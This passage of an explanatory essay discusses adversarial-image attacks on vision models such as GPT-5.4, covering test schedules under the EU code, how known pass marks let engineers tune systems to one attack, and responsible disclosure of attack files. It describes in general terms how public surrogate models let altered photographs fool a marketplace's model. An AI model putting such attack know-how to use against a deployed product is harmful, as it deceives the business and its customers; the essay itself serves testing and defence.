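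The EU code sets a similar schedule for the much larger models it covers. Companies run lighter evaluations at chosen points during a model's life and a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. The marketplace could likewise test its model on 200 photographs after a minor update and on the full 1,000 before a major one.

### Does a pass mark invite tuning to the test?

Engineers who know the pass mark and the attack can adjust a system until it passes, without making it robust to other attacks. Passing a test with a familiar attack can be very weak evidence of robustness. For example, one version of TGA-ZSR did well under two common attacks but failed under AutoAttack. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look powerful but soon fail against attacks their designers did not foresee.

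The company can reduce this problem by publishing the budget, the sample size and the failure limit while keeping the final attack secret. Secrecy makes the result harder for outsiders to check, so the company should publish the attack once a new one has replaced it. Repeated tests still gradually reveal a secret attack. If the engineers submit 20 versions and release the first that passes, they have in effect tuned the system to the attack, so the company should also publish the number of attempts.

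For a single product, having no pass mark is probably worse than having one. A team with a launch date can find a reason to accept almost any failure rate after seeing it, and a pass mark set in advance makes this harder.

The objection applies more strongly to a single pass mark for a whole industry. The success rate on a single model can depend heavily on the attack, as it did for GPT-5.4, so a legal limit of 5% would mean little unless regulators kept the required attacks up to date. The tolerable rate also differs between a shop and a hospital. A standard could more usefully specify how to run and report the test, and let each developer justify its own limit.

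### Do published attacks help attackers?

Public code helps a dishonest seller to some extent, because it saves most of the work. The developer can't simply patch the model, as it might patch an ordinary software flaw, and retraining may leave much of the weakness in place.

But developers need strong attacks too. If O-Attack had stayed secret, companies might have kept testing with older attacks that rarely fool GPT-5.4. Attackers could have found the same weakness on their own, since the surrogate models are public. Publication also lets researchers find errors in one another's tests, and such errors have been common in this field. For methods that work on open models, the case for publication seems stronger.

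An attacker can immediately use working attack files aimed at a particular product, while other researchers can learn most of what they need from the method and the overall results. A tester who finds such files should send them privately to the product's owner and the model's provider, and agree with them on a publication date. The date should not depend on a complete repair, which may never come. Ninety days, for instance, would give the marketplace time to add staff checks. The tester could then publish the method, the success rates and the model version, and share the altered pictures only with people who need them to repeat the test.
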